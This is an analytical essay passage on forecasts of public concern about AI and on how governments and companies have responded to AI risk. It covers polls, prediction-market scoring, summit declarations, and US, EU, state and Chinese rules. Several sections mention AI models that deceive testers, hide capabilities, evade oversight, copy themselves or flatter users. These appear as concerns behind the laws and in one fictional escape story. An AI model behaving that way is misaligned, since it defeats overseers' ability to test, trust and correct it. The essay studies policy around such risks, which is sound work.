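By contrast, the same people underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They expected it to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, with little visible effect on Gallup's poll results. It is therefore risky to infer from rapid growth in the industry that voters will soon care about it.

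Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Of the 111 valid ranges for public concern, 73% contained the answer, compared with 58% for revenue. Respondents were somewhat overconfident about public concern and much more so about revenue.

Worrying about AI does not have to lead to this error. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 story ends with an AI takeover in its unfinished last chapter, took part in the survey with colleagues from the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that they did particularly well against other forecasters on public salience. The post also announced a second AI Digest survey, which asked about public opinion again and closed in January 2026.

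Other groups also came closer than the AI Digest median. The last estimate on Metaculus' question *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* was 1.15%. On a copy of the question that Metaculus hosted for a Harvard student group, ten forecasters estimated 1.24% in February 2025. Those students could see later polls than most of AI Digest's respondents could, but their forecast was still about twice the eventual result.

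### Scoring one forecast

The Manifold market divided the possible answers into seven ranges, so its forecast shows how likely traders thought each was. The prices below date from December 2024. The Brier score for the whole forecast is the sum of the squared errors on all seven ranges.

| Share naming technology | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2% | 11% | 0 | 0.012 |
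| 0.21–0.5% | 20% | 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.51–1% | 18% | 1 | 0.672 |
| 1.01–2% | 17% | 0 | 0.029 |
| 2.01–5% | 16% | 0 | 0.026 |
| 5.01–10% | 10% | 0 | 0.010 |
| Over 10% | 8% | 0 | 0.006 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **0.795** |

An uninformed forecast that gave each of the seven ranges an equal chance would have scored 0.857, only slightly worse than the market.

This score is a little harsh, because it ignores how far away the wrong answers were. Probability placed on "over 10%" costs as much as probability placed on the range next to the right one. The ranked probability score avoids this by adding up

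(P − O)²

over the ranges, where P is the forecast chance that the answer falls in a given range or a lower one, and O is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. The market then scores 0.52, compared with 0.71 for the even spread. Its median was just above 1%, about half the AI Digest median. But the market had only three traders, which is too few to show that markets predict public concern better than surveys do.

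The scores also depend on where the boundaries between ranges fall. A forecaster certain that nothing would change would have put all their probability on 0.21–0.5% and received a Brier score of 2, the worst possible, because one month at 1% moved the average into the next range. The same forecaster would get 1 on the ranked score, still worse than the even spread, but their best guess would have been closer to the result than the AI Digest median.

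### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, made both of the group's mistakes even though she came third in the 2025 survey. In a review of her predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been "somewhat too bullish on public salience". She had also expected about $17 billion in revenue.

Cotra's median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the most important problem in December 2026. Her 20th percentile was 1% and her 80th was 7%, so she saw a one-in-five chance that the share would exceed 7%. A share that high would match or exceed the share who named war in the Middle East in September 2026.

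Gallup's September figure of 1% is at the bottom of Cotra's central range. If December's figure is the same, her forecast will be hard to judge, because a rounded 1% could be slightly above or below her 20th percentile. Her forecast is also for a single month, so chance affects it more than it affects AI Digest's average. AI Digest's apparent method gives 0.75% for June through September 2026, up only slightly from 0.625% at the end of 2025.

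Cotra called the metric awkward and would have preferred to track AI's median rank among issues, but she knew of no regular poll that measures it. The median rank would show whether AI was overtaking other problems even if few people ranked it first.

Cotra also forecast that optimism about AI would exceed pessimism by four points at the end of 2026, based on a David Shor poll that had found a lead of 4.4 points. Other polls have found much more pessimism. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. This result does not refute Cotra's forecast, which applies only to a poll with methods like Shor's.

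A similar Manifold question, *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2025, according to Gallup?*, used Gallup's measure of whether AI does more good than harm. Traders put the chance of improvement at 59% in December 2024 and 20% by September 2025. Gallup then reported that 12% of respondents expected more good than harm, down from 13% in 2024. The early forecast would have a Brier score of 0.35 and the later one 0.04.

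The follow-up, Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?*, has a drafting mistake that could cause a dispute. It requires a higher share than the 13% in 2024, but then counts 13% as enough. Traders gave "yes" a 33% chance.

### When concern will go mainstream

Metaculus forecasters have also answered the question *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?*, and the table shows how their predictions changed during 2025.

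| Date of forecast | People | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 72 | April 2025 | January 2026 | July 2027 |
| July 2025 | 73 | July 2025 | April 2026 | October 2027 |
| September 2025 | 77 | | December 2026 | |

Over about seven months, the median forecast moved eleven months later. Most of this shift would have happened even if forecasters had not lost confidence, because dates had passed without the event. In February 2025 they had put roughly 39% of their probability on dates before September, assuming the chance was spread evenly between the quartiles. Removing those dates and rescaling the rest of the February forecast gives a median of about March 2027. The actual new median was December 2026, slightly earlier than the old forecast implied.

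By some definitions, concern about AI ending humanity was already mainstream in 2023, when many Americans expressed it to pollsters. A definition requiring 10% on Gallup's open question was still far from being met in September 2026.

A newer question does not use the word "mainstream". Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) concerns the share who will name either as the most important problem in January 2028. In August 2025, the estimate from 136 forecasters was 19.3%. In October it was 20%, with a range from 9% to 37%. By July 2026 it had dropped to 11.7%, but the site showed only 96 forecasters, so the drop may partly reflect a change in who was forecasting.

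Some forecasters expected a low figure, reasoning that people care about the economy, immigration and the government, and that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% despite three years of AI news. Even the biggest problems had fairly low shares, although people could name more than one.

An estimate of 11.7% is still very high. It would put AI between immigration and the cost of living in the September 2026 results and require a nearly twelvefold rise from 1% in sixteen months. AI Digest's respondents had expected a more than fourfold rise in about a year, but the measured increase was less than twofold.

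Salience can jump quickly, though. The share of Americans naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April, then fell to 3% by July. A similar jump for AI would have to come at the right time to affect the January 2028 result. The forecast makes most sense as a bet on a major event or a presidential campaign about AI, because the polls so far show no steady rise that would reach the forecast level.

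### AI and abortion as political issues

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked a broader question on Manifold: *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue as abortion?* About 2,500 traders took part, and in December 2025 they gave "yes" a 77% chance. Alexander promised to judge by how much people discuss each issue in elections, how much money goes to interest groups, and how much of the political conversation is about each.

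In 2023 Alexander gave this a 20% chance. In December 2025 he pointed to a survey that, if taken seriously, meant AI was already a bigger political issue than abortion or climate change, and wrote that his prediction had failed. Other users replied that it was too early to settle the question because it asks about 2028 itself.

One trader also objected that people may choose AI from a list because it sounds important. The trader guessed that if the question were open-ended, about 1% would name AI, 5% climate change and 10% abortion. The guess about AI was good, but abortion also got only 1% in Gallup's December 2025 poll, so technology was already tied with it. In December 2024, Manifold had given a 51% chance that AI would rank at least as high as abortion in Gallup's poll in 2028.

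AI tied with abortion in Gallup's poll, but few people would say it mattered as much in American politics in 2025. Abortion has organised movements, and many voters will not support a candidate who disagrees with them about it. Gallup's question can understate political pressure, because an issue that 1% of people name can still decide votes.

Alexander's criteria have a different problem, because they could produce a "yes" in 2028 without any new pressure to address existential risk. Birnbaum reports that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to AI and lobbying for light regulation. This money would count towards a "yes", even though it is meant to reduce the constraints on AI companies. Communities' opposition to data centres would also count, though the main objections in the Quinnipiac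 poll were electricity costs, water use and noise.

### Many fear extinction, but few name AI

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 American adults that Public First conducted for Politico in September 2026, after a summer of AI incidents that may have moved opinion. In the survey, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. The total was 63%, while Gallup's figure for technology that month was 1%.

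The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Pollsters get the same gap on ordinary issues. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) reports how many Americans called each of several problems "very big" in April 2026. The table compares some of these answers with the nearest category in Gallup's open question that month.

| Problem | Very big problem (Pew) | Most important problem (Gallup) |
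|---|---|---|
| Affordability of health care | 73% | 3% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Drug addiction | 55% | Under 0.5% |
| Gun violence | 49% | Under 0.5% |
| Illegal immigration | 38% | 11% |

More people said gun violence was a very big problem than said so of illegal immigration, but far more named immigration when they had to come up with their own answer. Someone can worry about many things and still name only one or two. AI was not among the thirteen problems Pew tracked, so respondents could not have chosen it from that list, however worried they were.

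Gallup's question is also limited to the most important problem "today", so someone who sees a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity in thirty years can reasonably name food prices instead.

The 17% who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity are harder to explain. If they all believed this firmly, many of them would surely call it the country's most important problem. Yet even if everyone in Gallup's technology category came from this group, about 16 of every 17 in the group would have named something else. Some may have done so because they expect the destruction to be far off or impossible to prevent. Gallup also began its September interviews at the start of the month, before some of the news that preceded the Politico poll. But many of the 17% were probably expressing alarm about AI or dislike of it more than a considered estimate of the risk.

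A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a similar explanation for polls about concern. People may say they are "very concerned" about extinction to show that it would be very bad, even if they think it unlikely. The commenter expected this to raise the figures slightly. Another reader took the public's concern as evidence that Yudkowsky had been wrong to predict that there would be no fire alarm, although his prediction was about AGI's timing.

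Exaggeration of this kind should affect old and new polls alike, so changes over time are better evidence than any single figure. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

Polls differ on how wide that political gap is. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. But Politico found that 17% of people on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. People answering a broad question about "risks" can also consider jobs, privacy or their opinion of technology billionaires, which might explain some of the difference.

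Americans also want less drastic action than these fears might suggest. In the Politico poll, 48% supported pausing AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm humans, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and many hoped AI would lead to medical discoveries. Politicians could cite these results to support either new restrictions or faster development.

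CBS also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about AI in other ways. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities. If AI does climb Gallup's list, worry about jobs is at least as likely to be the cause as worry about extinction, and Gallup's technology category would not distinguish between them.

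Even the alarm of September 2026 did not make AI a leading election issue. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. Many voters would have agreed with candidates who promised to restrict dangerous AI, but candidates probably risked few votes by ignoring the subject.

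## What governments said, enacted and funded

Matthew Barnett, who had asked Metaculus what probability the US government would state, made his own prediction about governments in a November 2023 essay. He thought writers on AI risk kept assuming "an inattentive humanity" that would overlook the approach of dangerous AI and pass no substantial safety rules unless people from the AI safety community intervened.

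One of his examples was a 2022 story by Marius Hobbhahn. In it, one AI model tries to escape from its data centre and another hacks a large cluster of computers, but people forget the news as quickly as they would forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert replied that people would react more strongly to harm from a new, poorly understood technology that was becoming more powerful every year. Barnett thought 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point, because the extinction statement, congressional hearings, a British summit on AI safety and an American executive order had all come that year, although AI had done little harm so far.

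Barnett gave three reasons to expect regulation: people think ahead and often rely on well-informed experts; AI would improve noticeably over years, giving researchers time to demonstrate its failures; and people care about not being killed by AI.

He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 that include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. For example, developers might have to test a model in a realistic simulation, question it after altering its internal settings, or use a second model as a lie detector.

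Barnett had also asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, which policies he still expected governments not to adopt. Habryka named any testing system "that's robust to deceptive alignment", meaning one that would catch a model that behaves well only to serve hidden goals. Barnett wasn't sure whether this meant catching all deception or only the most dangerous kinds. Both men could be right, since a government could require sensible tests that a clever enough deceptive model would still pass.

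Barnett worried more about hasty rules than about a lack of rules. He pointed to a 1998 US copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks, even for people who were not infringing copyright. Since he expected substantial regulation by default, he advised people worried about AI to concentrate on making the regulation good.

### Four summit declarations

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) also names "unintended issues of control" as a source of substantial risk. It does not mention that people might lose control permanently or that everyone might die.

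People who worried about AI noticed the omission. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader gave the wording a B+, slightly better than they expected. The reader was more impressed by the number and importance of the countries that signed, and hoped for later agreements "with teeth".

In a statement in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised severe risks from models that could evade human oversight, including by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission, according to the text in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China did not join the statement. The ministers also hoped that, before the next summit, they would have proposals ready on which capabilities would pose severe risks.

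The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which governments agreed in Paris, contains no such proposals. Its signatories praised the earlier summits and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". They also discussed jobs and energy use, but not catastrophic harm or loss of control. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not (Krishnamurthy, 2025, *India, China, over 50 other countries sign declaration*).

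Judging by the declarations, the summits had already moved away from frontier risks in Paris, although The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) groups Paris with the earlier summits that emphasised those risks and contrasts them with India's focus on development. The shift went further in New Delhi in February 2026, where the AI Impact Summit (2026) produced a declaration that uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk".

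| Summit | Who signed | Closest wording to existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Catastrophic harm; "issues of control" |
| Seoul (ministers), 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Models that evade oversight, deceive people or copy themselves |
| Paris, 2025 | More than 50 countries, without the US and UK | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | None |

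The declarations are weak evidence of what governments believe, whether the wording is alarming or bland. France, Germany, India and Japan signed all four texts, and it seems unlikely that all of them stopped believing in the danger of catastrophic harm between May 2024 and February 2025. The wording probably depends more on what the host wants and how many countries have to agree than on what the signatories believe.

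International commitments can still have consequences. In June 2026 Germany decided to create an AI security institute modelled partly on Britain's. LawAI, a legal research group, links the decision to Germany's commitment in Seoul.

### What members of Congress have said

In January 2026 a LessWrong user published *What Washington Says About AGI*, a count of the members of the US Congress who take advanced AI seriously. The user had one AI model search for every member's public statements and a second model score them. The search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of the total. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously.

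The post names 21 members of Congress who take AGI seriously. It describes seven of them as mostly or only concerned about an AI race, usually against China, and eleven, about 2% of Congress, as clearly or mostly worried about safety. The other three are doubtful cases. Most of the members with the strongest concern about existential risk were Democrats.

Representative Brad Sherman, who raised the subject in a speech as early as 2007, compared humanity's position to that of the Neanderthals when our ancestors arrived. Bill Foster, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, said he had grown much more worried because many strategies that evolved in living things are deceptive. Don Beyer thought even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity was too high to ignore. A quotation that appears to come from Representative Jill Tokuda calls artificial superintelligence "one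 of the largest existential threats that we face right now". It is in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, from the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

The count is rough, as its author admits, because the scores are noisy and cover only members' public statements. It can also mislead. The post classes Senator Josh Hawley as worried about safety, for example, because of a remark about "the transhumanist revolution", which is hardly about extinction. At a hearing in September 2026, he said he did not know whether AI was an existential threat, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wanted companies to pay for the damage their products cause, and was impatient with "all of this talk about the end of the world".

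At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal told witnesses that they had described risks including "potentially even human extinction" (*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*). That December, Senate leaders held a forum whose title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, told the forum in writing that current systems posed no existential threat, but that building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment would most likely end in human extinction (*Malo Bourgon Statement*). In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023), who represented a technology think tank, traced most doomsday scenarios to the idea of "God-like AI". The senators who organised the forum took the subject seriously enough to spend time on it, but these opinions were the witnesses' own.

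By September 2026, Senate majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People close to the talks attributed them largely to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Cruz, however, wrote that the bill was meant to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" (Semafor).

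The draft bill that senators considered would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). It would also have let the government block unsafe models, but in exchange it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

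Other members proposed rules aimed more directly at the risk of losing control of AI. Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework under which the federal agency NIST would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, including through "loss of human control" (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Bernie Sanders, who asks on his official website whether AI threatens "human control of the planet", wanted to ban superintelligence and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, proposed a 20-year prison term for developing it. Senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, and by mid-October Congress had still not passed a federal AI law.

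### The American order and its repeal

The United States briefly had a binding federal rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Its definition of covered models included those that could use deception to evade human control, as well as those that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Officials had therefore put one of Barnett's main concerns into an order days before he published his essay.

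The order did not let officials stop a release. An article in Lawfare called the reporting requirements productive, but compared AI with aviation, where a regulator approves each new aeroplane before it flies. The order also made federal agencies write guidelines for their own sectors. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* explains that these guidelines affected private companies partly through safety requirements in government contracts.

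President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Stimson Center expected him to restore some of it, and in a sense he did when his AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed research on how AI systems work and how to control them as areas for investment. But encouraging research places no burden on companies, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described federal policy in October 2026 as relying mainly on voluntary pledges and on executive orders meant to sustain the AI boom.

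The one large exception came in June 2026, when, CNA reports, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Few American measures had harmed an AI company as much. But the suspension is hard to count as constraint in the sense used here. Washington acted without an AI law, and the same administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so it may have had motives other than fear of AI.

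Federal funding was modest. In late 2023 the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test advanced models, and Congress provided $10 million for it in the 2024 budget. That was roughly $1.50 of every million dollars in a federal budget of about $6.8 trillion. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including equipment and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40, the same number as on the team in the mid-sized country's invented ministry.

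In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as AI helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The institute survived the change of president, but existential risk is hard to fit within its new focus because nobody can demonstrate that risk in advance.

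### Binding rules in Europe and the American states

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025 these developers have had to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

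The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much closer to aviation regulation than anything in the American order, although developers don't need approval before they release a model.

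The Act's preamble lists the dangers legislators had in mind, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase copied exactly from the Bletchley Declaration. The phrase committed the summit's participants to nothing in November 2023, but the following year it became part of the reasoning behind a binding law. The preamble also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Most of its other concerns, such as discrimination and disinformation, have little to do with existential risk.

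The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Companies that follow it must always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. They are also expected to minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers, for instance by hiding what it can do. Barnett predicted quite a similar kind of rule, but for the United States.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The last category covers loss of control, but the threshold of 50 casualties is far below extinction.

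California requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The law does not prescribe how developers should look for such deception. Violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is a small sum for the companies the law covers.

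In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's less strict law. The final version requires companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and it takes effect in January 2027. Barnett expected rules to become stricter as AI improved, but New York dropped the ban on release, the bill's strictest provision, before Hochul signed it. Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law.

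### China

Chinese officials have described losing control of AI more plainly than the Bletchley signatories did. In October 2023, the government's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to always remain under human control. A year later, a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that listed uncontrollable AI as a risk. It described systems that might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans, which is close to the thesis of instrumental convergence.

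China's binding AI rules are mostly not aimed at the dangers the framework describes. The 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion and prohibit content that undermines state power or national unity. A chatbot could pass such an assessment and still pose all of those dangers.

This gap matters for James Miller's racing scenario, in which the United States and China each rush because they expect the other to. Several of the American legislators who take AGI most seriously cite China as a reason to move fast. Chinese documents that acknowledge the risk of losing control of AI give them some reason to think Beijing would rather avoid that too. But China has no binding limits on dangerous training, so an American who distrusts these documents can point out that they have placed almost no burden on Chinese developers.

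### Whether the warnings came too early

In 2023, a few months before Barnett's essay, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that efforts to publicise existential risk had been "too successful too soon". The writer thought that dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. In that case, by 2028 people would have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms, but nothing like extinction, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had risked their reputations on it would be embarrassed, and it would be harder to persuade anyone just as the real danger approached.

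Some readers disagreed. They thought nobody would look back on the warnings as absurd, because AI would keep doing impressive and unsettling things even if the worst was decades away. Another replied that the public would mostly notice the benefits and conclude that the "doomers" had held back something wonderful.

The American reversal in 2025 superficially resembles the backlash that the post predicted, and some critics did complain in these terms. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* mocked 2023 headlines about evil robots and argued that two small communities had shaped the coverage. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) drew a comparison with climate change and argued that shrill warnings about vague long-term risks push the public towards deregulation.

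But the timing doesn't fit very well. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it, too soon for many people to conclude that a prediction about the coming decades had failed. Republicans had already promised to repeal it in their 2024 platform, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. They could have made that complaint whenever the warnings came.

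The Deep View, an AI newsletter, offers another explanation. As American efforts to regulate AI became more serious in 2024, large technology companies campaigned against them, arguing that rules would stifle innovation. On this account, the companies fought back because regulation had become likely. If so, waiting a few years to warn people would only have postponed the fight, and the companies would probably have been richer by then.

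The views of Dean Ball, who co-wrote Trump's AI Action Plan, also count against the idea that the administration simply stopped believing the warnings. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and takes the risk of AI being used in bioweapons research seriously. Ball opposes early regulation because he fears that the wrong rules could lock society into a brittle political and economic order. Less public alarm in 2023 would not have settled this disagreement, because it is about which policies to adopt.

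The post was right that early support could disappear, as it did in Paris and New Delhi as well as in the United States, but its explanation has been less accurate. By September 2026 leading senators were again discussing catastrophic AI risks, and that year's advances and incidents had made the warnings of 2023 look less silly. The readers who expected AI to remain unsettling were closer to the truth. Nobody can know whether a later campaign would have produced more durable laws, and 2028, the year the post set as its test, has not arrived.

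### Barnett's forecast after three years

The table places the main items on the five levels of seriousness. Several fall between levels because officials mentioned loss of control without saying it could be permanent, or listed it among many reasons for acting.

| Item | Level | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul texts | Just short of acknowledgement | No extinction or permanent loss of control |
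| Paris and New Delhi texts | None | |
| Worried members of Congress | Mention, or acknowledgement by an individual | They do not speak for Congress |
| Senate safety talks, 2026 | Briefly close to priority | Focused on weapons, and stalled |
| US order, 2023–2025 | Weak constraint | Reporting only; loss of control was one concern of several |
| US institute | Resources | Small, and later redirected |
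| EU AI Act | Constraint, in part | Most of its reasons are other risks |
| California and New York laws | Weak constraint, in part | Low threshold for catastrophe; small fines |
| China's safety framework | Acknowledgement | Not binding |

Barnett was right that governments would pay attention to the risk. They noticed it years before anything catastrophic happened, and some wrote it into law, which is hard to reconcile with stories in which nobody reacts until the end. Christiano was also right that governments would grow concerned and study the dangers in advance.

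The people Barnett argued against were right about other things. Muehlhauser expected elites to fall short even when warned, and the American record so far consists of an executive order that lasted 15 months, a small institute and a Senate bill that was not introduced before the recess. Habryka's doubt also stands. Europe's code comes closest to addressing it by asking companies to minimise deception in their models, but it does not give them a test that a deceptive model cannot pass.

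Barnett's forecast runs until the end of 2034, so nobody can score it yet. If the chance of such a rule were the same every year, 60–90% over the whole period would imply roughly 8–19% a year. Three years without one would then be more likely than not (54–78%), and would lower the forecast to about 49–81%. Barnett expected regulation to increase as AI did, so he would have put more of the chance in later years and should lower his forecast by less.

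Forecasters on Manifold remain close to Barnett's original view. In 2026 they put the chance of deception rules before 2035 at 82%, apparently on the question he wrote. That forecast appears on the page for another Manifold question, *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, which resolved "no". A "yes" required a federal law or executive order meant to make it illegal for leading companies to publish dangerous models.

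Manifold traders also gave an 82% chance that the United States would require testing of frontier models by 2028. Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance of mandatory federal safety checks before 20 January 2029. Their forecast was the same in June 2026 as in August 2025, when Metaculus' *Will community prediction rise for AI safety checks* (2025) asked whether it would rise. State laws might count for the Manifold question but not for the Metaculus one, which could explain part of the gap. If state laws don't count on Manifold, 82% looks far too high, because Congress has yet to pass any AI law.

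Barnett's advice to concentrate on the quality of rules depended on governments regulating AI by default. It made sense in the EU and California, where legislators were going to write rules anyway. But people who followed it in Washington after 2023 would have been improving the details of federal rules that the next president revoked or Congress never passed.

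## What AI companies promised and what they kept

With no federal AI law, the largest American developers have mostly set their own limits. In Muehlhauser's 2013 collection, James Miller thought investors could fund a dangerous project even if they understood the danger, while Paul Christiano thought companies would need systems they could control and so would pay to solve control problems.

### Miller's investors and Christiano's customers

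Miller's story of two countries that race because neither trusts the other to go slowly also applies to companies, but he made a stranger argument about companies themselves. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), he imagined a public firm trying to build an AI that would become the centre of a vast new economy. He later explained the idea in MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*. The firm can fail and lose its investors' money, succeed and make them rich, or set off an event that makes money worthless, perhaps by killing everyone.

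Suppose that $100 invested in the firm has a 10% chance of returning $500 and otherwise returns nothing, while $100 in an ordinary fund returns $110. If failure leaves the world intact, the firm's shares are worth $50 on average, so a sensible investor buys the fund. If failure ends the world, the fund pays out only in the 10% of cases where the firm succeeds. The fund is then worth $11 on average while the shares are still worth $50, so the danger makes the shares the better investment.

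This works only if the investor's choice barely affects the chance of disaster. Muehlhauser, the interviewer, objected that investors could refuse to fund such a firm. Miller replied that somebody who doubted the danger would take their place, and that if this firm didn't build the AI, another almost certainly would.

Robin Hanson at first dismissed Miller's assumptions without saying why, but later gave Muehlhauser his reasons. He expected a whole AI industry in which each firm makes a small part of the product and each innovation adds only a little, so no single firm could remake the world overnight. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, his review of Miller's book, Hanson also doubted that one human-level AI could make itself more powerful than the rest of the world within weeks. Miller conceded that his analysis "does become worthless" for anyone who sufficiently discounts an intelligence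 explosion.

Companies can race even without such an explosion, if going slowly loses them customers, staff or investment and they can't trust their rivals to slow down too.

Christiano expected control problems to get harder only gradually. His other main premise, as quoted in *Elites and AI*, is that as long as developers' solutions are not quite satisfactory, developers will have about as much reason to improve control as to make their systems more capable. If control is very poor, they will have a very strong incentive to fix it. For example, a company whose coding assistant deletes customers' files will lose those customers unless it fixes the problem.

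The weak point is that the failure has to be visible and hurt the company. An AI that behaves well until nobody can stop it would not hurt its maker before then. Some failures even please customers, as when a chatbot flatters a user who is losing touch with reality.

The two arguments differ most over promises that would slow a company down without improving its product. Miller expects companies to drop these promises when rivals get close. The incentive Christiano describes gives companies no particular reason to keep them, though it would lead companies to keep working on control.

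### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on "superalignment", its name for the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. It aimed to solve the problem within four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the new team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20%.

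OpenAI is not known to have published figures that would show whether it kept the promise. It could argue that other safety teams' work counts toward the total, or that the four-year period doesn't end until July 2027. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, keeping the promise would take 2% of the new total. The promise still looks broken on the available evidence. It was unusual in naming a share that outsiders could have checked.

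### The Seoul commitments

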